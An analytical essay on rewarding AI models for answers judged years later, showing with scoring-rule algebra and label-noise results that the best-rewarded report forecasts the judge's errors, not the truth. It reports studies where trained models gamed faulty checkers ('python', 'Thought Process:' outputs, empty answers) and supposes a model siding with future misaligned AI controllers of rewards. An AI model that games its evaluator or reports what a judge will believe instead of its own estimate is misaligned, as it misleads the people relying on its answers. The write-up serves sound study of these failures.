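# Predicting the eventual judge instead of the truth when AI answers are evaluated later

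## What deferred evaluation is and why it is proposed

Deferred evaluation is a way of rewarding an AI model for an answer that nobody can check when the model gives it. Months or years later, a judge who should by then know more evaluates the answer, and the reward depends on that evaluation. The judge may be a panel of experts, one trusted person or a stronger AI model. Some of the most detailed designs are for human scholars and forecasters, but they apply to AI models with few changes.

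Suppose a government plans to raise its minimum wage in 2027, and a minister asks an AI model whether the rise will have reduced employment among workers under 25 by 2032. Employment statistics for 2032 won't be enough to settle the question, because they won't show how many young people would have had jobs without the rise. Under deferred evaluation, the developer asks the model for a probability, say 70% that the rise will have reduced employment, and stores the answer with its date and the exact wording of the question. In 2037 a panel of labour economists studies the evidence and rules the claim true or false. The developer then scores the stored probability against the ruling and gives the model a reward based on the score, a number that training uses to make similar answers more or less likely. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, describes much the same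 arrangement in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, where a group predicts what a trusted judge will say ten years later about how much a policy added to GDP.

The judge is whoever rules on the claim, and the verdict is the judge's final ruling, which can be true or false or a probability. A resolved outcome, by contrast, is an observed event, such as an election result, that settles a question without relying on anyone's opinion of the answer, as far as possible. Somebody still has to read off the result. Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, points out that ordinary forecasting platforms have judges too, with a very simple job such as looking up a GDP figure on Wikipedia. Many questions fall between observation and opinion. For example, one entry in *long list of ai questions*, which was written for forecasters, concerns average yearly spending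 on AI training worldwide from 2024 to 2040, as a multiple of 2023 spending. The money will have been spent, but nobody may have a reliable total, so the question goes to a council of experts for its best estimate in 2040.

To turn a verdict into a reward, the developer needs a formula that gives the model no reason to exaggerate or hedge. A proper scoring rule does this by giving the best expected score for stating one's real probability of the event scored. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. If a model's real probability is 70% and it answers 70%, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the panel rules the claim true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when the panel rules it false. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would give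 an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and so would hedging at 50%. In the minimum-wage case, the event scored is the panel's ruling, not the actual effect of the wage rise, so the model gets its best expected score by stating the probability that the panel will rule the claim true.

### Why developers want a substitute for outcomes

Developers have little need for deferred evaluation when outcomes arrive quickly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) sketches a faster loop, in which one AI system writes questions about tomorrow's newspaper, another forecasts the answers, and a third scores the forecasts when the newspaper comes out.

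Fewer outcomes are available for training as the forecasting horizon lengthens. For events one to twelve months away, Forethought expects too little data to train a forecaster's finer intuitions, but enough to teach a model which kinds of reasoning tend to work. Beyond a year, it expects no outcomes to train on, which leaves human feedback. Models learn slowly even from short-range outcomes because each one is noisy. A good forecast can turn out wrong by chance, and a single election result is weak evidence of whether 70% was the right probability. A 2025 position paper, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, identifies this noise and the scarcity of similar events as difficulties for training. It adds that developers cannot just use past events to get more questions, because a model already knows the outcomes of many of them.

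Waiting longer would not help answer how minimum wages affect unemployment, because that question compares the world with one that never existed. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, gives this question and how common life is in the observable universe as two examples where people confidently hold contradictory answers and neither side makes an obvious error. Strategic advice raises a similar problem. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) is optimistic about AI systems that do high-level strategic analysis, but grants that such work can be harder to verify than a mathematical proof.

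Other claims could be checked, but doing so would take time and resources. As Evans and colleagues note, scientists can test a single prediction from AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, by running the relevant laboratory experiment, but they cannot do this for every prediction.

Mathematics and programming avoid most of these problems because software can check the answers. Toner writes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that tasks of this kind have been central to the progress of "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, and that it was an open question how far the gains would spread to tasks that can't be checked automatically. One response is to have a language model grade the answers immediately. *LM as RM* proposes this for both easy and hard cases, because rule-based checkers need reference answers, which are often hard to obtain or verify.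 *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) goes further and uses no reference answers. An evaluator model answers questions about the trained model's output, and the reward rises with the probability of the desired replies. The results were similar to those of training with checkable answers, but the paper warns that the trained model may satisfy the evaluator without solving the task.

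*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a fictional example of how this could look for long-range questions. In the story, a model's one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. Asked in August about a November election, it gives an answer that is more polished than its short-range forecasts but turns out to be wrong. This happens because only forecasts that resolved within about a month were scored against real outcomes in training. Longer-range forecasts were graded immediately for quality, so the model learned to produce impressive reasoning for them.

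Deferring evaluation is meant to provide a better grader, which becomes more attractive as models improve. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they evaluate. If evaluators understand less, they must either penalise claims they cannot verify, and lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept them, and leave the system free to lie. Waiting seems to avoid this choice, because a judge in 2037 will have a decade of extra data and perhaps AI tools far better than the model that gave the answer.

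### The main proposals and their judges

A reward given in 2037 is of little use for training a model in 2027, because the developer will have retired the model long before then. Any workable design must therefore somehow make the late verdict available during training.

In *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson proposes a market in future evaluations of scientific papers. Each paper would have a small chance of being evaluated in, say, 30 years. If a paper is chosen, separate groups of historians, unaware of one another, would rank it against its contemporaries, and the median would become its official rank. They would consider the importance of the topic, the truth and novelty of the claims, the strength of the arguments, how much influence the paper had, and how much it could have had with more attention. Traders today would buy and sell assets whose eventual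 payment depends on that rank. Because they could sell long before the 30 years are up, the market price would provide a current estimate of a paper's rank, even though most papers would never be evaluated.

In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, Hanson prefers judges from the distant future because they will know which lines of thought proved fruitful and will have better tools for tracing how ideas influenced each other, though he concedes that they will know our world less well. Money set aside today will also earn interest, which can pay for more of the judges' time. At a 7% real return, one dollar becomes a million in 204 years. *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, a version for authors who believe that the world has overlooked them, uses more modest figures. At 3% a year, a fee of $10 per work grows to about $190 in a century, and if historians examine only one work in a hundred, they can spend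 nearly $20,000 on each one they examine. To prevent generous marking, Hanson gives the historians a fixed total of attention to divide among the works, so they cannot reward their patrons by rating every work highly.

In Hanson's 2018 proposal, a later generation of historians may re-evaluate the judges' work after another 30 years, and each generation after that may re-evaluate the one before it, without end. Market prices estimate how far future historians will agree with present ones, and help decide who gets to judge. This gives each generation a reason to be careful, but no judgment is ever checked against an observed fact. A historian who expects successors to share a prejudice has nothing to gain from correcting it. One reader of *Shoulda-Listened Futures* objected that the winners of historical disputes also win the admiration of later generations, and doubted that an American loyalist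 of the late 1700s would get a fairer hearing today than at the time. A reply under the same post accepts that some biases could last very long, but defends the proposal on the grounds that others will fade.

Hanson suggests a comparatively cheap trial in which several teams of historians rank work that is 30 to 300 years old, to see how well the teams agree. This would show whether such verdicts are consistent enough to bet on, but not whether they are right, since teams with the same blind spot would also agree. He treats questions with a clear answer, such as the mass of the electron neutrino, as the easier case. For abstract claims, he has suggested bets to be settled by a consensus in the distant future, and only if there is one.

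In *Truthful AI*, the extra knowledge comes more from effort than from the passage of time. Evans and colleagues describe a full evaluation of a statement in three steps: working out what it claims, establishing whether the claim is unacceptably likely to be false, and deciding whether an AI system should have been able to recognise this. Doing this for every statement would cost far too much, so they propose tiers. The lowest is cheap, public software that anyone can run on a mildly suspicious statement. The highest is an exhaustive investigation, perhaps with an advisory panel of specialists or a jury of randomly chosen people who get enough time to learn the subject. The lower tiers are meant to predict what the highest tier would conclude. A case moves up when the prediction is very uncertain or when someone will pay for further investigation. Because full investigations become rare,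 each can be thorough.

The hope is that people who have good reason to believe the top tier will also have reason to believe the lower tiers' verdicts, provided they can see that developers have optimised those tiers to predict the top tier's findings. This depends on the top tier being trustworthy, which Evans and colleagues present as an assumption. They also limit what they ask of the top tier. On questions that the evaluators cannot settle, such as the minimum wage, they suggest penalising overconfident statements and allowing any that express enough doubt. A developer who takes the minimum-wage question to a panel in 2037 and insists on "true" or "false" is asking for more than they propose.

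Gooen's 2018 proposal has the same structure on a smaller scale. In his example, everyone trusts the scores that a reviewer named Samantha gives research papers, but she cannot read every paper. Other people predict her score for each of 100 papers, and she then reviews ten chosen at random. This lets her spend perhaps 40 hours on each paper she reviews instead of four. Gooen says explicitly that the predictors rarely predict the true value of a thing and instead predict the result of one particular evaluation process. He does not treat this as a problem. It may be harmless in Samantha's case, since her judgement is what people wanted more of.

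Gooen later asked how much the judge needs to know, and reached a very different conclusion from Hanson's. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, the judge starts by reading everything the predictors have written down. Further research may move the judge's estimate up or down, but if the predictors are well calibrated (events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time), their forecast already equals the average of the estimates that research could lead to. From the predictors' point of view, the extra research only adds luck to their scores. Gooen therefore suggests that the judge needs only roughly the information the predictors had, and should use it to check that they were calibrated. The argument holds if the predictors are well calibrated, but he acknowledges that this can't be assumed in practice. If an AI model's honesty is in doubt, a judge who learns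 nothing new has little chance of catching a claim that was wrong from the start.

The judge can also be a machine. In one version of the scheme, an AI model recommends a strategy today, everyone agrees that the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years will score it, and forecasting systems predict that score now. Instead of setting a fixed date, the organisers can wait until there is an AI system they would trust to score the strategy. Using an AI judge fits the expectation that AI will keep improving, and it spares human experts the work. It also means the judge does not yet exist, so nobody can examine how it evaluates answers before relying on its verdict.

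Arun's *Recursive forecasting* splits the delay into shorter steps. To forecast a November election in August, the model predicts what it will say in September about its October forecast. In September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the election. Each answer earns a reward soon afterwards if it matches the next one, and the last answer has to match the election result. The reasoning is that a model that can foresee an error in a later forecast could also avoid it when making that forecast, so its best strategy at every step is to aim for the final result. Arun says the result at the end is essential, because without it the model could say anything as long as its later predictions agreed. He also warns that if the model expects misaligned AI systems to control the rewards by the time they are due, it will give the answers those systems would reward.

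No event like an election result will settle the minimum wage question. An answer can be checked only against the panel's verdict and, at most, the verdict of some later panel. The economists of 2037 may well know far more than anyone does in 2027, and a model rewarded for matching their verdict has a strong incentive to predict it. That reward might teach the model to report what the wage rise did to young people's jobs, or only what the panel will say about it.

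## Why the reward is highest for forecasting the verdict

The reward depends only on the stored probability and the panel's ruling. The wage rise's actual effect on young people's jobs matters only so far as it influences the ruling, which also depends on the panel's data, methods and opinions. A model that uses information about these can therefore get a higher reward than one that reports only its estimate of the effect on employment.

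### The best report and the cost of any other

Let T be 1 if the wage rise reduced employment among workers under 25 and 0 if it did not. Let J be 1 if the panel judges that claim true and 0 if it judges it false. Let x be everything the model knows when it answers, including what it knows about the panel. Under the truthful policy, the model reports its estimate of the probability that the claim is true, p = P(T = 1 given x), and under the later-judge policy it reports its estimate of the probability that the panel will judge the claim true, q = P(J = 1 given x).

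Suppose the model reports some probability r. With probability q the panel rules the claim true and the Brier score is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − q the panel rules it false and the score is r². The expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) comes from the model's uncertainty about the panel and does not depend on the report r. The term (r − q)² is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so the best report is q. A truthful model, which reports p, has an extra expected loss of (p − q)². If the panel gives a probability instead of a ruling, the best report is the model's expectation of that probability, by the same algebra.

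Changing to another proper scoring rule would not help. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines strictly proper rules as those with only one best report. All of them penalise any report other than q, and only the size of the penalty for reporting p varies.

Weather forecasters have the same problem because they score forecasts against instrument readings, not the weather itself. Naveau and Bessac (2018) explain in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* that a proper score cannot, on average, rank any forecast above the distribution of the recorded data. If a thermometer adds random error to the true temperature, its readings vary more than the temperature does. A forecaster who describes the temperature perfectly will then score worse than one who widens the forecast to allow for the thermometer's error.

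How far q lies from p depends on the panel's errors. Let m be the probability that the panel rejects the claim if it is true, and f the probability that the panel passes it if it is false, both given x. The panel can reach a verdict of "true" in two ways, by accepting a true claim or by passing a false one, so

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove this formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. They work on learning from noisy labels, which means training a classifier on data where some labels are wrong. A verdict is also a label that can be wrong. Subtracting p from both sides gives q − p = (1 − p)f − pm, so one kind of error (f) raises the best report and the other (m) lowers it.

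Suppose the model has good reason to think that the wage rise will not reduce youth employment, and puts the claim at p = 0.1. It also knows that economists rely on a survey that counts young people who left work to study as having lost their jobs. If the claim is true, the panel will almost certainly say so, and m = 0.05. If it is false, the survey will probably mislead the panel, and f = 0.6. Then

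q = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.635.

Reporting 0.635 has an expected loss of 0.635 × 0.365, or about 0.232. Reporting the truthful 0.1 adds (0.635 − 0.1)², or about 0.286, for a total of about 0.518. The model therefore gets its best expected score by reporting that the claim is probably true, even though it assigns the claim only a 0.1 probability of being true. Under the logarithmic score, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the expected losses are about 0.66 for reporting 0.635 and 1.50 for reporting 0.1.

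Waiting for a better panel reduces the penalty for honesty, but forecasting the verdict still scores better. If half the panels that the survey would have misled have noticed the flaw by 2037, f falls to 0.3 and the best report falls to 0.365. The truthful report then has an expected loss of 0.302, compared with 0.232 for the best report.

### Random errors and errors the model can foresee

In the example, the model gains by departing from the truth because it can predict which way the panel will err. Errors it cannot foresee do much less damage. Suppose clerical mistakes lead the panel to record the wrong ruling on a fraction e of claims, whether they are true or false. Then m and f both equal e, and the formula reduces to q = (1 − 2e)p + e, the version given in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015). Every report moves towards one half without crossing it. With e = 0.2, a model that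 gives the claim a probability of 0.1 should report 0.26, and one that gives it 0.9 should report 0.74.

The table compares four judges for the same claim, which the model puts at 0.1.

| Judge | m | f | Best report | Expected loss of best report | Expected loss of truthful report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Records one ruling in five wrongly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.192 | 0.218 |
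| Sometimes notices the survey's flaw | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.365 | 0.232 | 0.302 |
| Usually trusts the survey | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.635 | 0.232 | 0.518 |

Menon and colleagues show that errors in the verdict preserve the better yes-or-no answer if m = f and m + f is below 1 on each question, even when the rates differ from question to question. At m + f = 1 the verdict carries no information about the truth. With m = f = 0.5, for example, it is equivalent to a coin toss. When m and f differ, keeping their sum below 1 is not enough. In the survey example they add up to only 0.65, yet the better answer changes from "false" to "true". Because f = 0.6 there, the best report is above one half for any p, so a model that must answer yes or no should say "true" whatever its evidence about employment. The weakest condition that protects the yes-or-no answer is that the more probable verdict always matches the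 more probable truth, which *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls class-preserving noise.

Even harmless-looking noise is a problem for anyone who needs the probability itself. The minister might, for example, plan to cancel the wage rise if the chance of job losses is above 10%. If one ruling in five is recorded wrongly, a model trained on the verdicts outputs 26% when its real estimate is 10%, so the minister would have to raise the threshold to 26%. Menon and colleagues prove that every threshold except one half shifts in this way, by an amount that depends on the error rate for each question. The minister would have to know that rate to correct for the shift.

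More verdicts would not reveal the panel's error rate. If the model gives a claim a probability of 0.1 and the survey misleads the panel, the chance of a "true" verdict is 63.5%. The chance is the same if the model gives the claim 0.65 and a careful panel errs 5% of the time in either direction. Someone who sees only the verdicts cannot distinguish these cases, however many similar claims the panel rules on. Im and Grigas (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. When the chance of a wrong label depends on both the question and the true answer, a learner with only noisy labels has a worst-case error that stays proportional to the average noise rate. Removing that error requires some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data. A language model may well have learned the truth about minimum wages from other sources,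 but training on the verdicts will not make it prefer that truth to the panel's view.

Whether an error counts as random also depends on the model. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of a large set of claims, and a panel rejects 5% of true claims. On one claim in ten, the panel relies on a flawed survey and passes 60% of false claims; on the others it passes 5%. If the model cannot identify the survey claims, it can use only the average pass rate for false claims, 10.5%. Its best report is then about 0.19 on every claim, and reporting 0.1 instead lowers its expected reward by 0.008 per claim. If the model can identify them, its best reports are 0.635 on the survey claims and 0.14 on the rest. Reporting 0.1 then lowers its expected reward by an average of 0.030 per claim, almost four times as much, although the panel is exactly as accurate as before. A more capable model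 can therefore have more to gain from forecasting the same judge, and a developer who knows only the judge's average accuracy cannot calculate how much.

Experiments on training language models with faulty automatic checkers show the same contrast between random and systematic errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write programs while randomly corrupting some of its pass-or-fail rewards, with new errors drawn each time. The model's average score stayed within one percentage point of the score of a model trained on clean rewards at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses.

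In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave the checker systematic errors instead. Their models learned to add and subtract decimals, and the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound working and stopped improving early. When it was "python", they wrote imitation computer code with an invented output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who review 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers*, report that accuracy in the "python" case fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did far less harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate.

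A stored probability can't contain a magic word, so errors tied to particular questions are closer to the panel's case. Zhang (2026) studied these in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using a public set of programming tasks whose tests passed some wrong programs. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error never averages out. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and noted which ones passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This small audit predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

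A bigger panel would reduce random errors, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but not errors that the members share, such as those from all using the same survey. AI judges appear to share a lot of errors. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

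The calculation identifies the policy with the highest expected reward, but training may not produce it. A training algorithm samples answers from the model and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely, so it can only reinforce behavior the model already shows at least occasionally.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this process as a competition between types of answer. If good answers pass the checker more often than bad ones, the bad ones die out, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. If bad answers pass more often, they replace the good ones. The second case applies when the survey-trusting panel judges a false claim about the minimum wage in a yes-or-no question. The correct answer, "false", matches the panel's verdict 40% of the time and the wrong answer 60%, so training would make the model worse on such questions.

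In their analysis, when several types of good answer earn the same reward, the type that was most probable at the start eventually replaces the others, and a type with no initial probability never appears. The truthful and later-judge policies tie in this way throughout training if the panel makes no errors on the training questions, because both policies then give the same reports. Which one the model learns depends on its earlier training, on which policy is easier to learn, and on chance. A developer could not infer from a high score that the model is truthful, because it might follow the panel on the first question where the panel is wrong.

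Even when a wrong answer earns a higher reward, training sometimes doesn't make it more common. Zhang trained copies of a small model for 400 steps, some with the leaky tests and some with the larger set. The leaky tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs in an audit had real bugs. But the share of such programs did not grow during training, and on new tasks the two groups ended only 0.2 points apart. The model already made the same mistakes before training, and training seems to have preserved them without adding more. Zhang limits the finding to small models and short training runs.

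Training has led other models to exploit their judge's errors fully. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and by the end 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another, ten training runs used the same judge and differed only in their random starting conditions, but five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

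During training, a model is probably more likely to happen upon forecasting a panel than upon an empty answer that passes. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, much of it opinion and argument, so a model that can answer questions about minimum wages has had plenty of practice at predicting what economists say about them. The model is therefore unlikely to start with a near-zero probability of following the later-judge policy. Training may not select that policy, but a developer can't count on the model never trying it.

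### The objection that every label is a judgement

One could object that none of this is specific to deferred evaluation. A GDP figure is an official estimate, and a temperature record may rest on faulty instruments or on a reconstruction from radar data. Even in mathematics, the standard example of a checkable subject, somebody has to build the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used answer-checking programs accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. The proof checker Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person or a model still has to write a statement that captures the intended problem, and an audit of five benchmarks found many statements that did not. If J always stands for somebody's record of the truth, then every model trained on labels learns to predict that record,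 and a panel in 2037 is another imperfect way of recording the truth.

The objection is right that the best report is q for any label, including an election result, so a model trained on resolved outcomes is not rewarded for truth alone. But the penalty for honestly reporting p, (p − q)², can be close to zero for one label and large for another, depending on how often the label is wrong and how well the model can predict the errors. Officials do miscount votes, but rarely by enough to change the winner, and a forecaster would struggle to predict when that will happen.

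Labels also differ in what a model has to learn to predict their errors. If a weather station's thermometer reads one degree too high, a model will score better by adding a degree to its estimate of the true temperature. This makes its answer less accurate, but the model has learned a fact about an instrument, which engineers can discover with a second thermometer and then correct. Knowing what meteorologists believe about the climate would not help it predict the reading. Professional opinion does help a model predict the panel of economists. The model gains by knowing which surveys the members trust, which schools of thought they belong to and which arguments persuade them, and there is no second instrument that would expose their shared mistakes.

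In a simple labelling game, two players see the same picture and earn a reward if they describe it with the same word. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, imagines a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other player will. That player does better to write just "lynx". Lehmann describes such games as guessing games about majority opinion, and advises scoring answers against the truth wherever it is available. A model that has spotted the flaw in the survey is in the same position as that player, because it is rewarded for reporting the flaw only to the extent that the panel is likely to find it too.

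Many labels fall somewhere between the election and the panel. When a council of experts estimates worldwide spending on AI training in 2040, a model will predict the council's estimate better if it knows both what companies actually spent and which published estimates the members tend to believe. The more complete the companies' accounts are, the less it helps to know which estimates the members believe.

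## When a forecast of the judge equals the truth

Sometimes the model gains nothing from knowing what the panel believes. If the panel has all the model's evidence and more, starts from the same assumptions, and gives its verdict as a probability, the model's best forecast of that verdict is its own estimate of the truth. The later-judge policy and the truthful policy then produce the same number, so an honest answer also earns the best expected score.

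### The proof

Let x again be everything the model knows when it answers, and p its probability that the claim is true. Let e be whatever else the judge learns before 2037, and suppose that the judge still has x. The model and the judge share a prior if they would have assigned the same probabilities to everything before seeing any evidence, including how likely each piece of evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. A judge who shares the model's prior, reasons correctly and finds e will give the verdict

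V = P(T = 1 given x and e).

The model does not know which e the judge will find, so it averages over all of them:

expected V = Σ P(e given x) × P(T = 1 given x and e) = Σ P(T = 1 and e given x) = P(T = 1 given x) = p.

The second step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the third adds up all the ways the claim can be true. Statisticians call this result the law of iterated expectations. The model's forecast may rule out the judge's final probability being close to p, but the average of that forecast must still equal p, because any reason for a higher or lower average would already have changed p.

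The same reasoning supports Gooen's remark that a judge's extra research only adds luck to the predictors' scores. The proof also holds however much the judge learns, so a panel in 2030 and a panel in 2060 have the same expected verdict, provided that both still have the information the model had. If a model's best reports for the two dates differ, it must be predicting a bias in at least one of the panels.

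### One test and three judges

Suppose the claim about young workers' jobs starts with a probability of 0.5, and the model's evidence raises it to 0.7. The judge later runs a test that is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and whose errors are independent of the model's evidence. The model's probability of a positive result is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

A judge who also has the model's evidence updates to a probability of 0.63/0.66, or about 0.955, after a positive result and 0.07/0.34, or about 0.206, after a negative one. The expected verdict is 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.70, consistent with the proof.

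A judge who never sees the model's evidence starts from 0.5 and moves to 0.9 or 0.1. The expected verdict is now 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1, or about 0.63. This judge reasons perfectly, but the model has to move its answer towards the prior because the judge will not know why the prior was too low.

The third judge has the model's evidence but must answer "true" or "false". This judge says "true" after a positive result and "false" after a negative one, so the model's best report is 0.66.

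| Judge | Verdict after a positive test | Verdict after a negative test | Best report | Extra expected loss from reporting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model's evidence, gives a probability | 0.955 | 0.206 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Lacks the model's evidence, gives a probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.0052 |
| Has the model's evidence, answers true or false | true | false | 0.66 | 0.0016 |

The penalties are small here because the model has little evidence that the second judge lacks. If the model's evidence had brought its probability to 0.99, it would score best with that judge by reporting 0.81, and the penalty for honestly reporting 0.99 would be about six times as large.

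A forced yes-or-no verdict can also push the best report toward 0 or 1. If the model's evidence gives the claim a probability of 0.95, a negative test lowers the third judge's probability only to 0.68. The judge then answers "true" whatever the test shows, so the model's best report is 1. A minister who read that report would think the model was certain, even though it gives the claim a 5% chance of being false.

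Asking the panel for its probability removes this distortion. Drawing the ruling at random, with the panel's probability as the chance of "true", would also remove it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) consider such a draw in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* but prefer to score against the probability itself, because the draw adds needless variation to the payments.

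### Errors the model cannot foresee

The best report can equal p even when the judge is worse than the proof assumes. Let the judge's error be V − T, the verdict minus the truth. The expected verdict is p plus the expected error given x, so the best report equals p exactly when the expected error is zero given all the information the model has. For true-or-false verdicts, this condition is (1 − p)f = pm, which means that, given the same information, the claim is as likely to be false and passed as it is to be true and rejected. The third judge above has m = f = 0.1, but at p = 0.7 the two sides are 0.03 and 0.07, so the best report is 0.04 below p.

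A judge can meet this condition even if it is systematically wrong. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) discusses an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher about a magician called Persi. There is a 90% chance that Persi knows how a fair coin landed; otherwise he guesses. He is so persuasive that anyone who listens to him becomes certain he is right, although only 95% confidence is justified. If Persi advises the judge, the judge will be overconfident every time. But a model that knows nothing about the coin should expect verdicts of 1 and 0 with equal probability, so its best report is 0.5, which is also the correct probability.

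But if the model has seen the coin land heads, it should report 0.95 instead of 1, because Persi may guess wrong. Only the model's knowledge has changed from the previous case.

### The reflection principle and its counterexamples

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in which the judge is the same person at a later time. Van Fraassen defended the reflection principle in "Belief and the Will" and later generalised it (van Fraassen, 1995). Under this principle, someone who learns that they will later believe a claim to degree r should believe it to degree r now. A person's present confidence should therefore equal the confidence they expect to have later. If the panel replaces the later self, this becomes the condition that the best report equals p.

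The critics' main examples, as van Fraassen describes them, resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens' song. Briggs sorts the counterexamples into six types and proves a qualified version of the principle that avoids them. Reflection holds for people who are certain that they will learn only truths and that they will update correctly, by moving to the confidence they already assign to the claim given what they learn. For everyone else, Briggs subtracts a correction from r, equal to the amount by which they expect r to overstate what true evidence would support. Averaged over all possible verdicts, the correction equals the gap between the model's best report and p.

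Several of the counterexamples describe ways a real panel could fall short. One, from William Talbott, concerns lost information. Someone eating spaghetti for dinner expects to forget the meal and remember only that they eat spaghetti one night in ten. Their later confidence that they ate it will be 0.1, even though the plate is in front of them now. A model rewarded by that later verdict would do best to report 0.1, and telling the truth would add about 0.81 to its expected Brier loss. In the minimum-wage case, the model might have read payroll records in 2027 that an agency deletes before the panel meets. Hanson's far-future historians are more exposed to this problem than a panel ten years away.

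Keeping the records may not be enough. In an example by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace the memories of that journey with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain road can see where they are, and nobody will tamper with their memory, but on arrival they will be only 50% confident that they came through the mountains, because they would remember the mountains either way. A panel in 2037 could be in the same position with genuine payroll records if forgeries had become common enough that it could not tell real records from fake ones.

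Other failures involve the judge's reasoning. David Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who expects to take it can forecast their later opinion almost perfectly, but should ignore that opinion when deciding whether they can fly. Ordinary statistical mistakes have milder effects. Suppose the judge in the first version of the example treats one test as three independent tests that agree. The verdict will be about 0.999 or 0.003, and the model's best report drops from 0.70 to 0.66, almost the same as if the judge had to answer yes or no.

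Changes in standards are harder to classify. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at a university where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe, and who expects to become 90% confident there that God exists. The university might teach the student to notice a kind of evidence they had missed, ruin their judgement, or do some of both. The student should adopt the expected later opinion now if the university only teaches, ignore it if the university only ruins their judgement, and give it less than full weight if it does some of both. Economists might likewise accept a new kind of study by 2037 because it is better or because it is fashionable. The model's reward is the same either way, because it depends only on the verdict.

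One of the six examples is not a failure of reflection. A scientist at a small-town university believes in a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in this position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Luc Bovens, whose work the example draws on, thought it counted against reflection. Briggs replies that if the later doubts will rest on true and non-misleading evidence, the scientist should already share them. By the same argument, forecasting a judge is a legitimate way to learn about the world when the verdict will rest on such evidence. A model that expects economists to find good grounds for rejecting its claim should lower its own estimate now.

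Van Fraassen's original defence of reflection used a Dutch book, a series of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. If a person's present and later opinions conflict in a way they can foresee, a bookmaker can profit by betting with them at both times. Briggs argues that this exposes self-doubt, a suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent, and that self-doubt can be reasonable. The argument gives even less reason to call a model irrational for expecting its judge to err, because the model and the judge are separate parties, and a bookmaker can profit from any two parties who disagree.

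### Evidence the judge never gets

A later judge may know a lot but still lack evidence that the model had. Srinivasan and colleagues give a general result for this case, assuming a common prior. If the judge does not see the model's report, the model's expectation of the verdict is its own probability, shifted towards what an observer without its private evidence would believe.

The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets more evidence. Its proven upper limit falls by a constant factor with each additional piece, provided that the pieces are independent of each other once the truth is fixed. Five studies based on the same flawed survey would not have this effect. In the example of the judge who lacked the model's evidence, the best report was 0.63 when the judge ran one test. It rises to 0.68 with three independent tests and to 0.69 with five, close to the honest 0.70, even though the judge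 still never sees that evidence.

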